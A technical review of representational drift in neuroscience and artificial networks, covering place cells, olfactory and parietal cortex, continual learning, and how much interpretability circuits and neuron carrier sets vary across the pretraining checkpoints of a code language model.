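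A fifth dataset showed neither trend. Its eight animals had known the environment for six to nine days before the recordings began. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* (2025) describes a similar pattern in well-trained mice, in which the cells' place tuning drifted over six days but the proportions of active cells and place cells stayed constant. Ratzon and colleagues would place these animals in the third phase of learning, the undirected random walk.

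This explanation fits the data, but the fit is not a strong test, because Ratzon and colleagues chose the four datasets for their short familiarisation periods. An eLife reviewer of the first version of their paper had objected that the process in the model was much less steady than drift in familiar environments. Following the same animals from their first visit until both measures level off would be a more convincing test.

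### Input that a network has learned to ignore

Pashakhanloo found that ignored input speeds up drift in four kinds of small network. Two learn by SGD and two by Hebbian rules, which adjust a connection according to the activity at its two ends. He copied a trained network many times, continued training each copy on different random samples, and measured how quickly their representations changed. He controlled both the noise and the task, so the experiment can establish a cause.

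For a Hebbian network with n inputs and m outputs, the diffusion rate is approximately

D ≈ η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8

where η is the learning rate and λ is the variance of the ignored input, which the formula assumes to be small. The useful input has a variance of 1. Doubling λ makes drift four times as fast. With 30 outputs, increasing the inputs from 50 to 80 raises the number of ignored dimensions from 20 to 50, so drift should become 2.5 times as fast. The simulated rates matched the theory closely.

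In a nonlinear example, a network with ten hidden units had to reproduce a position on a ring from two inputs and ignore six noisy ones. Each hidden unit came to respond to one part of the ring. Between steps 1.25 million and 5 million, the units changed which parts they responded to, although the output remained nearly perfect. The similarity between the hidden representations of any two positions also stayed stable. Noisier irrelevant inputs again sped up the change. A label such as "this unit detects the top of the ring" could therefore become false without any sign of it in the output.

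Most of a sentence's content is irrelevant to subject-verb agreement in the same sense. But a language model uses that content for other predictions instead of discarding it, so Pashakhanloo's formulas don't apply directly.

### Networks that keep learning new tasks

*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* studies a setting closer to language model training. Ten recurrent networks of 256 units each learned 18 cognitive tasks one after another. After each task, the researchers saved a checkpoint and ran it on the same held-out trials from the first task.

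In naive sequential training, a network trains only on the current task. With replay, it also trains on 300 stored trials from each earlier task. Naive training reduced accuracy on most old tasks to near chance, and the networks' internal states at distant checkpoints were nearly uncorrelated. This change doesn't count as drift because the networks had forgotten those tasks. With replay, accuracy was at least 0.95 for almost every combination of task and checkpoint. The few exceptions included tasks that require a response towards a stimulus, when tested just after the network had begun learning to respond away from it.

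Although performance was stable, the full activity patterns at the first and last checkpoints correlated at only 0.59. Three other measures help show what changed.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation between first and last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble rate vector | Every unit's average activity over a trial | About 0.63 |
| Spatiotemporal population vector | Every unit's activity at every moment of a trial | 0.59 |
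| Population vector | Every unit's activity at one moment | Between 0.43 and 0.59 |
| Tuning curve vector | One unit's activity over the course of a trial | About 0.43 |

The timing of each unit's activity changed more than its average level. For example, a unit that is active early in the trial at one checkpoint and late at another can keep the same average activity even though its time course has changed. These measures compare activity, so a correlation of 0.59 does not mean that 41% of the units the task depended on had been replaced. Identifying those units would require ablation or interchange interventions.

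The same study trained ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, on 20 successive sets of five image classes. With replay, the network retained the first set, but its representations of those images drifted, more so in later layers. Part of this change may have been a rotation of the whole representation. Centred kernel alignment compares the similarities between images at different checkpoints and ignores rotations. In the last three of the network's four stages, it was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. The correlations between individual activation patterns fell substantially over the same period. A probe direction from the first checkpoint could fail after a rotation even if the similarities between the images survived.

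Other training methods produced different amounts of drift. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, almost froze the representations, but the networks then learned later tasks poorly. Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs, produced intermediate drift.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept replay and added a penalty for moving the first task's activations away from their original values. Stronger penalties reduced drift without harming the first task, but lowered accuracy on new tasks. This is causal evidence that holding old representations in place can restrict learning. It does not prove that drift itself is useful, since the penalty may also have blocked other necessary changes. The experiments also did not vary task order, so they cannot show how much the drift depends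 on which tasks come in between.

### Neurons followed for a month

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in five mice that had already learned a task in virtual reality. A mouse ran along the stem of a T-shaped maze, where white or black walls indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. The researchers imaged the posterior parietal cortex, which helps link what the animal sees to what it does, on most days for about a month.

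On a given day, about 29% of active neurons carried enough information to predict the type of trial better than chance. Only about 2% of neurons did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Neurons usually gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, and fewer than 5% switched their preference from one type to the other. The population's overall activity and how well it predicted the type of trial nevertheless stayed much the same from day to day.

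In a separate group of mice, the researchers inhibited this area with light. Performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance, even weeks after the mice had learned the task. The claim that the task depends on this area remained true for weeks, while a list of its most informative neurons soon went out of date. The researchers did not inhibit those neurons individually, so the results show that the information neurons carried changed, but not whether the task came to depend on different neurons.

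Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed these recordings to ask whether another brain area could still read the changing code. They fitted linear decoders for the mouse's position, speed and direction. A decoder fitted to one day's data became less accurate as the time between fitting and testing grew. A decoder fitted to several days at once worked on all of them, though significantly worse than decoders fitted to each day separately.

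Redundancy alone does not explain why a shared decoder worked, because the real drift was also partly confined to directions that disrupted the readout less. When Rule and colleagues simulated random drift that degraded single-day decoders at the observed rate, shared decoders performed considerably worse than on the real recordings. A decoder that kept learning from its errors needed to change its weights by only about 10% per day to compensate for the real drift, compared with 93% for random drift.

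Results from the olfactory cortex were less encouraging. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, cemented silicon probes in place in mice and followed 379 single units (signals attributed to individual neurons) in six animals for 32 days. Every eight days, they presented four or eight odours seven times each. A classifier that used the first 200 milliseconds of the response identified 74% of odours on the first day and 33% on day 32, where chance was 25%. Training a classifier on several earlier days did not help, whereas Rule and colleagues found that it did in parietal cortex.

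Drift slowed when the mice smelled an odour every day. The population's response to familiar odours then rotated by about 0.4 degrees per day, compared with 0.9 degrees for unfamiliar ones. When daily exposure stopped, the difference disappeared. The slower drift agrees with the theoretical prediction that frequent inputs have more stable representations. Pairing an odour with a shock did not slow the drift, although the mice continued to flee from that odour.

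Drift is stronger in some brain areas and cells than in others. In the olfactory bulb, which supplies the olfactory cortex, *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) reports that a classifier's accuracy in awake mice fell from 52% to 33% over four weeks but remained well above chance. *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* (2025) found that the number of stable place cells grew with repeated learning. These cells carried more information about the task than less stable ones, and mice with more of them performed better.

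### Behaviour, arousal and recording errors

Neurons can respond differently to the same stimulus because the animal's behaviour has changed. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, examined mice that watched the same 30-second film clip many times in two blocks more than an hour apart. Neural responses differed most between viewings when the mouse's pupil size, a sign of arousal, had changed most. Animals whose behaviour stayed similar showed little drift between the blocks. A researcher who considered only the film would have mistaken the effect of arousal for a change in the visual code. These recordings covered hours, and other causes may matter more over weeks.

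Driscoll and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation by modelling each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, its position, the type of trial and other variables. If only the behaviour had changed, a model fitted on one day should still have worked later. It did on neighbouring days, but over weeks its predictions became no better than those of a model without these variables. This is a good reply for the measured variables, but unmeasured behaviour, such as eye movements, could still contribute.

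Schoonover and colleagues argued that fluctuating arousal could not explain changes that accumulated over a month. The gaze experiment by Yuan and colleagues weakens this argument, because changes in gaze accumulated too. But recording errors are unlikely to explain the olfactory results. The electrical waveforms of individual units barely changed (median correlation of 0.97 over 32 days), and the same units in the same sessions drifted at different rates for familiar and unfamiliar odours.

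Two more recent studies test whether behaviour causes drift. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) recorded the position, speed, acceleration and forces of mice moving through a maze. If behaviour had caused the drift, the drift should have been strongest where behaviour changed most, but it was about equally strong throughout the maze. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which sends signals towards CA1, while mice repeatedly explored familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that at least part of the drift comes from the brain's own circuits. Behaviour probably explains a substantial share of the drift in some experiments, especially short ones in visual cortex,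 but it seems unlikely to explain all of these results.

### How far the analogy with language models goes

A released language model does not drift while people use it, because its weights are fixed. The same prompt produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. Yuan and colleagues showed that changing inputs can easily look like drift in a network with fixed weights. They weighted pictures by where people had looked in each session and passed them through the vision network CORnet-S. In all four layers they examined, the activations differed more the further apart the sessions were. A change in a deployed model's activations is therefore evidence of different inputs, unless the developer has updated the weights.

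Brains also have sources of change that these models lack. Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024), in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*, explain drift by combining learning with spontaneous fluctuations over days in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) produces drift in a model by changing only how easily neurons fire. A language model's weights change only during training steps, so a month in a mouse's life has no equivalent number of steps. The finding that 80% of location-tuned parietal neurons changed their tuning in 30 days therefore cannot be used to estimate how many attention heads would change during training.

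The comparison is better for a model that is still in training or receives regular updates. Like the replay networks, such a model has to preserve old abilities while learning new ones, and it can do so while its internal arrangement changes. How fast it drifts is still unknown. Ratzon and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units for 10 million steps in most of their simulations, about 70 times as many as in a Pythia run, while a language model has far more components and learns many more things at once. Measuring its drift requires checkpoints of the model itself, where researchers can at least be certain they are looking at the same neuron each time.

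## Telling a change in the network from an error of measurement

Researchers use a limited number of prompts to estimate which neurons or heads carry a behaviour, and a second estimate from the same weights usually differs somewhat from the first. The difference between estimates from two checkpoints therefore includes both the change in the network and the errors in the two estimates.

### Measures of overlap

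Suppose A is the set of carriers at an earlier checkpoint and B the set at a later one. Then

retained share = components in both sets / components in A

turnover = 1 − retained share

Jaccard index = components in both sets / components in at least one set

If the two sets are the same size and share a fraction o of their members, their Jaccard index is o/(2 − o). A retained share of 0.84 is therefore equivalent to a Jaccard index of 0.72, so two studies may seem to disagree only because they used different measures.

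Two other measures use the scores of all components, so they need no cut-off for membership. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two measurements rank the components. It gives thousands of components with almost no effect as much weight as the few that matter. Cosine similarity treats each list of scores as a vector and measures the angle between the two. High scores affect it most, and it stays the same when all the scores in a list are multiplied by the same positive factor.

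Deciding whether two circuits are "the same" also requires a cut-off. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compared the circuits that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, uses to add numbers in 64 combinations of lengths. With a cut-off of 0.4 on the rank correlation between circuits, all 64 combinations fell into one group. At 0.6 there were about five groups, and near 1 every combination had its own.

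Each measure also needs a chance baseline. Two random sets that each contain 5% of the neurons share 5% of their members on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.026. Small sets often share nothing. For example, two random sets of five heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small have no head in common 84% of the time. Unrelated rankings have a correlation of about zero. The baseline for cosine similarity depends on the scores. It is near zero if positive and negative scores balance, but about 0.75 for two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

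### Why the same weights give different lists

A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small by direct intervention. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and with gradient-based attribution it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10% of the mean.

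This error matters most when several components do similar work. Suppose two heads carry copies of the same information, with true effects of 0.50 and 0.48, and the cut-off selects only one of them. If each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, the choice is little better than chance. Repeating the measurement on a second sample of prompts may select the other head, though neither has changed.

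The wording of prompts also affects which circuit is found. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that better scoring can reduce the variation between samples of prompts, but that the variation from rephrasing is hard to reduce because circuits seem to depend on the template. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, reports a milder effect. After the instruction was reworded, the circuit for one task in Qwen2.5-7B had a Jaccard index of 0.75 with the original, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for circuits from two halves of the same data and less than 0.05 for random circuits. The effect presumably depends on how much of the template changes. Even for a single question, finding a faithful circuit is partly a matter of luck. In *Query Circuits* (2025), a method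 that failed to find one for the original wording found small, faithful circuits for some of its paraphrases.

Rerunning the same prompts reveals almost none of the variation caused by rewording them. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three commercial model services call software functions. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning produced 11 to 58 times as much variation in scores as rerunning them. The study concerns behaviour, not circuits, but in both cases it is easy to underestimate measurement error by only rerunning the same prompts.

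### How much circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used three standard tasks, which were subject-verb agreement, indirect object identification and Greater-Than. In indirect object identification, the model has to continue "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it has to complete a range of years with a later year. They scored the connections between components with EAP-IG, a gradient-based method.

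They varied the prompts in three ways. First, they bootstrapped the original dataset 100 times, drawing prompts with replacement so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the whole search on each sample. Second, they generated new datasets of the same kind. Third, they paraphrased the prompts. For each circuit they computed the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole model.

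They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts because these were too simple, so their averages do not cover the same tasks. The table also gives averages that exclude the agreement task, calculated from their results for each task.

| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index, all tasks tested | Jaccard index, without agreement | Circuit error, all tasks tested | Circuit error, without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
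| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Paraphrasing and new datasets produce about the same circuit error on the tasks that both tests cover, although paraphrasing seems to halve the error overall. The gap between the first two rows is odd, because in theory a bootstrap sample should disturb an average about as much as a new dataset of the same size. But for indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error was 0.66 with bootstrapping and 0.15 with new datasets, which suggests that the two tests differed in more than the choice of prompts. The results are good evidence that circuits vary a lot, but weaker evidence about which source of variation matters most.

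Circuits found with different datasets can be similar to one another and still not match the full model's behavior. In Llama-3.2-1B, the agreement circuits found with new datasets had a Jaccard index of 0.80 with one another, but they disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts.

The search settings matter as much as the prompts. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and six of them gave circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20. One of those six was the median circuit, the most typical of the seven, and the other five had a Jaccard index of only 0.09 to 0.57 with it. When they varied many choices at once in GPT-2 small, 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

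One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The index counts all connections equally, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing periphery can get a low score.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) leaves out unstable components. Its method deletes each example in a dataset with probability p, runs a circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the component appears in clearly more than a share τ of the runs, certifies it as outside the circuit if it is missing from more than that share, and abstains otherwise.

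In outline, the guarantee works as follows. Take two datasets that differ in r examples. A run that deletes all r of them gives the same result for both datasets, and this happens with probability pʳ. The share of runs that include a component can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ. If this is no more than τ − 0.5, the majority of runs still put the component on the same side. Solving for r gives

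r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, so the guarantee covers one inserted, deleted or replaced example. With p = 0.99 it covers 59 edits, but each run then keeps an average of only one of the 100 prompts they used for GPT-2 small. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the true shares are estimated from 1,000 runs. In practice the procedure was very repeatable, with circuits for 100 image classes having a mean Jaccard index of 0.973 across 40 random seeds.

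The certificate covers only edits to the dataset. Rewriting all 100 prompts with a new template counts as 100 edits, which exceeds the largest radius. The certificate also applies to one fixed set of weights, so it does not show that a component will stay in the circuit after further training. Still, if the method certifies a component as inside the circuit at one checkpoint and outside it at the next, a few unusual examples are unlikely to explain the difference.

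### Drawing the prompts twice

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measures the noise directly in OpenCoder-1.5B, an open language model for code with 147,456 neurons in its MLP blocks. It looks for the neurons that respond to a given Python construct, such as the "for" loop. For each construct, a generator writes 720 prompts that use it normally and 720 in which the same word occurs in another role, such as in a comment or a name. A neuron's score is its average activation on the first group minus its average on the second, divided by how much its activation varies on ordinary code. The 7,373 neurons (5%) with the highest scores are called the construct's carriers.

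The generator then writes a second battery of prompts to the same specification, with the same eight basic forms of the construct but new names, values and surrounding code. Wilam calls the two batteries twins. At a trained checkpoint, the carrier sets from the twins overlap by about 0.84, so the noise floor is 0.16. In an untrained network the overlap is 0.28, well above the 0.05 for random sets, so the prompts and the architecture alone produce some agreement.

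Suppose that 46% of the carriers at one checkpoint are missing from the set at a later one. Subtracting the noise floor of 0.16 leaves 0.30, which is the figure that *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) reports for checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart late in pretraining. Even a complete change would give only about 0.73 to 0.80 on this measure, because different constructs share some carriers. Another correction divides the retained share of 0.54 by the twins' overlap of 0.84, which gives 0.64, or a turnover of 36%. Because the two corrections give different results, a study has to state which one it uses.

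An overlap of 0.84 is a Jaccard index of 0.72, which is below the threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggest for circuits. Researchers can still detect change from a noisy list if they know how noisy it is. Subtracting the whole noise floor may even be too cautious. Every checkpoint receives the same prompts, so part of the sampling error is probably the same at both checkpoints and cancels out.

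The twins do not capture every error. Because they share the eight basic forms, they miss the variation that other forms would cause, so Wilam resamples the forms to calculate error bars. Changing the proportions in the mix of surrounding code also moved the scores, by a median of 2.3 times the distance between the twins. Coarser definitions of a neuron's ordinary variation changed which neurons made the list, giving sets that overlapped with the original ones by only 0.73 to 0.87. But one of them changed the measured turnover by just 0.003 to 0.005, presumably because it affected all checkpoints in a similar way.

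### Four false results

Wilam had expected the carriers of most constructs to eventually stop changing. The planned analysis looked for a date after which the retained share stayed above 0.70. Its first version found several such dates, but all of them came from errors in the method.

Carrier sets overlap less the further apart two checkpoints are. Wilam compared each checkpoint with a later one that had seen 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens. Near the end of training, only the closest later checkpoints were available, which raised the overlap and made twelve constructs seem to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens. For one construct at a single checkpoint, the retained share was 0.61 when the later checkpoint had seen 1.56 times as many tokens and 0.72 when it had seen 1.25 times as many. None of the twelve dates passed the corrected rule, which accepts a date only if two ways of choosing the comparison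 checkpoint agree and at least two later checkpoints confirm it.

A short branch of training caused another error. OpenCoder's developers had continued training from one checkpoint with a falling learning rate, for only about 6% more tokens. The checkpoints on this branch were so close together that nearly every retained share was above the 0.70 threshold from the start. As a result, all 169 constructs seemed to settle at the branch's first checkpoint, which could have been mistaken for an effect of the lower learning rate. The corrected rule requires the retained share to start below the threshold and then cross it.

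The third error concerned the strength of the response. Dividing a neuron's response by its ordinary variation makes neurons comparable at one checkpoint, but that variation shrinks during training. If the response falls from 1.0 to 0.8 while the ordinary variation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the standardised response rises from 2.0 to 2.7. In the data, the standardised response rose for 144 constructs, while the raw response fell for 148. Someone looking only at the standardised response would have concluded that the network responds more and more strongly to most constructs.

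The last error came from dividing turnover by the number of steps. An early draft described the change per 1,000 steps as "roughly constant" throughout pretraining, although late checkpoints were much more than 1,000 steps apart. Turnover neither grows in proportion to steps nor starts from zero. A turnover of 0.46 over 25,000 steps is 0.018 per 1,000 steps, yet two measurements of the same checkpoint already differ by 0.16. The first correction fitted a curve but forced it through zero, which created a minimum rate of change that was not in the data. When Wilam compared checkpoints at fixed distances and subtracted the noise floor, the change was slowing. A constant rate would have looked like evidence for a steady random walk.

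### Errors in the ablation itself

Researchers often confirm a list of carriers by ablation, but the ablation code can be wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 small. Each layer of the model has 12 heads, and a matrix called the output projection mixes their outputs before they enter the residual stream. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, when each number already contained contributions from all the heads. The correct method zeroes the head's slice before the mixing.

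On a task that involved copying repeated words, the effects of the 144 heads as measured by the faulty code and the correct code were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057). The two lists of the five most important heads had none in common, which is the most likely result for two lists chosen at random. A researcher who used the faulty code at one checkpoint and the correct code at another would find that all five heads had been replaced, even if the network had not changed.

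Accuracy can hide the effects of an ablation. GPT-2 small solved 99.5% of the copying problems and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison. Its arithmetic accuracy therefore couldn't fall any lower, and an ablation could make the model much less confident in its copying without changing its answer. The log-probability of the correct answer can still change in both cases. Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B has the same ceiling problem as copying.

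An ablation also needs matched controls. Huang chose five heads on 100 copying problems and tested them on another 100. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads. But there was no reliable evidence that the chosen heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun), so the result doesn't show that they are specialized for copying.

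Comparisons over training need these controls at every checkpoint, because further training might make a network more sensitive to any damage. Ablating the carriers would then have a larger effect even if the network had not come to rely on them more than on other components.

### What a study has to report

A comparison of carriers at different checkpoints should report at least the following:

- the checkpoints, the number of steps between them, and any change in the learning rate or data
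- the prompts, method, cut-off and measure of overlap, all of which have to stay the same
- the noise floor from fresh prompts at each checkpoint, and the result with a second template
- the overlap expected by chance, and the overlap with the carriers of an unrelated behaviour
- the effect of ablating the carriers on new prompts, in log-probability, next to matched random sets.

To claim drift, a study must also show that the behaviour stayed the same on a measure that is not at its floor or ceiling. The turnover must exceed the noise floor and accumulate over at least three checkpoints.

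Turnover close to the noise floor is not enough to show stability, because a poor method has a high noise floor. For sets of equal size, the average bootstrap Jaccard index of 0.56 corresponds to 28% turnover from noise alone, which could easily hide the replacement of one carrier in twenty. The study therefore has to report the smallest change it could have detected.

One way to find out is to add an artificial effect to the data and check whether the analysis detects it. Wilam tested the opposite claim, that no construct settled, by inserting artificial settling into the measured series. The corrected rule detected more than 99% of the abrupt cases, but none of the gradual ones inserted at 1 trillion tokens or later. The analysis could therefore have missed gradual settling that began late in training in the carriers of some constructs.

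## Neurons followed through language-model pretraining

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam used the twin batteries of prompts, with their noise floor of 0.16, to follow the carriers of 169 Python constructs through nearly all of OpenCoder-1.5B's pretraining. According to the model's technical report, *OpenCoder* (2024), pretraining covered 2 trillion tokens in four passes over the data. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps and then stayed at 0.0003 until a short final phase. The long constant phase makes the run useful for studying drift, because a falling learning rate would slow changes in the weights whatever else was happening.

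The record has 35 checkpoints. The first 20 are 1,000 steps apart and run from 4.19 billion to 84 billion tokens. Each of the other 15 is at 1.25 times the token count of the one before, and the last is at 2.03 trillion tokens, or about 485,000 steps. A construct's carriers are again the 5% of the model's 147,456 neurons that respond to it most strongly. None of the carrier sets settled in this period, contrary to Wilam's expectation.

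### Loss, reliance and membership

Wilam measured behaviour at positions where Python's grammar narrows down the next token. For example, a colon must follow "for x in y", and "in" usually follows "for x". Only 16 of the 169 constructs have suitable positions, which give 24 series of losses. By 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training, the loss had fallen in 15 series, stayed flat in 6 and risen in 3. Over the rest of training, 20 series were flat, 4 rose and none fell.

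By then the model had little left to learn at these positions. Where the grammar forces the next token, the loss is about 0.09 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the correct token. Where a few continuations are possible, the loss is between 0.55 and 0.59 nats, close to the 0.57 that would result from predicting only from how often each continuation occurs in the prompts. Whether a series counts as flat depends on the tolerance. Under the strictest setting Wilam tried, 14 of the 24 series count as rising, so it is safer to say that the behaviour stopped improving than that it stayed exactly the same.

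Wilam then ablated each construct's current carriers and compared the rise in loss with the rise from ablating random sets of the same size.

| Tokens seen | Extra loss from removing carriers (median) | 95% interval | Constructs above the random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 nats | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 nats | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

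An extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third. The effect varies widely between constructs. For "try", the increase was 5.95 nats, which divides the probability by about 380.

The growth is more convincing between the first two checkpoints than afterwards. From 84 billion tokens to the end, the median rises, but the intervals largely overlap. At both of these checkpoints, 8 of the 16 constructs had carriers whose removal did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets. The size of the effect also depends on how Wilam standardises the activations. Using the same scale for all positions in a prompt gives a final effect of 0.73 nats instead of 0.40.

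Wilam could measure membership of the carrier sets for all 169 constructs, and it was still changing at the last checkpoint in every case. Wilam's test with artificial settling showed that the corrected rule would almost certainly have caught an abrupt settling between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, or a gradual one that began by 500 billion. It could have missed a gradual one that began much later. The rule reported no settling in 338 unaltered series.

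### How quickly the sets change

The sets changed more slowly as training went on, even though the learning rate was constant. The table gives the median turnover after subtracting the noise floor.

| Distance between checkpoints | First measurement | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.54 (at 4 billion tokens) | 0.19 (just before 84 billion) |
| 20,000 to 30,000 steps | 0.40 (at 84 billion) | 0.30 (near the end) |
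| 50,000 to 100,000 steps | 0.53 (at 84 billion) | 0.35 (near the end) |

The ceiling of 0.73 to 0.80 on this measure hardly changed during training, so it does not explain the slowdown. The 5% cut-off does not explain the result either. Wilam repeated the analysis with six cut-offs, which gave sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons, and found nearly the same pattern each time, with no settled construct.

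The figures are compatible both with carriers that would eventually settle in a longer run and with change that keeps slowing but never stops.

### An old carrier set in the finished model

An old carrier set can still identify neurons that matter, even if few of them remain in the current set. To test this, Wilam took the carrier sets from 84 billion tokens and removed those neurons from the model at the end of pretraining, which was possible for 14 of the 16 constructs. Only 14% of the old carriers were still in the current sets, about the same share that two different constructs typically have in common (13%).

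Removing the old sets raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing random sets (interval −0.01 to 0.42). Because the interval includes zero, the old sets cannbe distinguished from random ones across the group of constructs, though this does not prove that the old sets had no effect. The difference from the current carriers is clearer: removing the old sets raised the loss by 0.28 nats less than removing the current carriers (interval 0.11 to 0.77).

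For 4 of the 14 constructs, removing the old set still did more damage than removing any of the 320 random sets. If old sets were no better than random ones, the expected number of such constructs would be 14/321, or about 0.04. Wilam concludes that whichever neurons are current carry the function. That seems right for most of these constructs, but the median doesn't show the few for which the old set still mattered.

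The random sets are also a weak control. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam found that carriers are concentrated among neurons that respond to many constructs. Removing a carrier set, old or current, may therefore do more damage than removing a random set simply because the carrier set contains generally important neurons. Removing the carriers of a different construct would be a stricter comparison.

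The information remained easy to decode. At three trained checkpoints, linear probes distinguished a construct from the same word in another role with a median accuracy of 99.8% to 99.9%. These scores are too close to the maximum to reveal much about change. Each checkpoint also had its own probes, so the result does not show whether a probe from an earlier checkpoint would have worked on a later one.

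### Neurons that leave and return

Between neighbouring checkpoints, Wilam counted about 18 million cases in which a neuron left a construct's carrier set. In 57% of them, the neuron later rejoined the same set. The median absence was 10,000 steps. Of the comparison neurons, which were outside the set at the same moment, only 17% later joined it.

Measurement noise near the cut-off explains few of these departures. In 92.5% of them, the neuron's score fell by more than the difference between its scores on the twin batteries. These neurons were still 3.3 times as likely as the controls to return. However, a third of all departed neurons did not fall far and still ranked between the top 5% and the top 10%.

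Although individual neurons returned, the sets as wholes did not. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the set most similar to a given checkpoint's set always came from a neighbouring checkpoint, and similarity kept falling with distance between checkpoints. This rules out noise around a fixed arrangement, which would not count as drift, and also switching back and forth between a few fixed arrangements. Wilam describes the current set as a changing sample from a lasting pool of neurons able to carry the construct. The size of the pool and what makes a neuron part of it remain unknown.

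Of the neurons that fell well below the cut-off, 97% carried some other construct at that point, compared with 88% expected by chance. A neuron that stops carrying "for" therefore usually stays active, whereas many of the units in Ratzon and colleagues' simulated corridor went silent. Intervening on an outdated list of neurons could miss the intended ability and disturb others.

### A walk that covers less and less ground

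Changes in the weights show a similar slowdown. If successive updates were independent, a weight would follow a random walk, and its typical distance from the starting point would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Adam and related optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so over 25,000 steps the expected distance is

0.0003 × √25,000 ≈ 0.0003 × 158 ≈ 0.047

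Wilam found that, over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights in layer 12 moved about 0.65 times as far as expected from a free random walk early in training, and about 0.30 times as far late in training. Over 25,000 steps late in training, they moved about 0.014, a distance a free random walk would cover in only 2,250 steps. Later updates must therefore have undone much of what earlier ones did. Wilam calls this a confined walk, and the confining region seems to shrink during training.

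The expected distance is partly an assumption, because OpenCoder's release does not specify which optimiser the developers used. The fall from 0.65 to 0.30 is more reliable, since the same assumption applies to both figures. Late checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would allow a direct check of whether individual steps remained the same size, but the record has none after 84 billion tokens. The record also covers only one of the model's 24 layers.

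The weights in this layer's three matrices grew by 81% to 89% during pretraining. This growth could itself slow the turnover of carriers, because a change of fixed size rotates a longer weight vector by a smaller angle. The carriers' weights moved as far as those of random neurons in the same layer, to within 1.4%.

### Five candidate causes

Wilam cautiously discusses five possible post hoc explanations for the changing membership. One is free diffusion, in which gradient noise pushes the weights at random along the valley. The weights did move in a partly noise-like way, which supports this explanation. But at a constant learning rate, free diffusion should continue at a steady speed, and the observed change slowed down.

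The theory of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also predicts slower drift for more frequent inputs, and Wilam adopted this prediction before looking at the data. At each of the 19 early checkpoints, Wilam correlated how common a construct is with the share of its carriers that survived to the next checkpoint. The theory predicts a positive correlation, but the median was −0.07 at these checkpoints and −0.03 at later ones. A pilot with 30 constructs had given a correlation of +0.54, but this did not replicate with 162.

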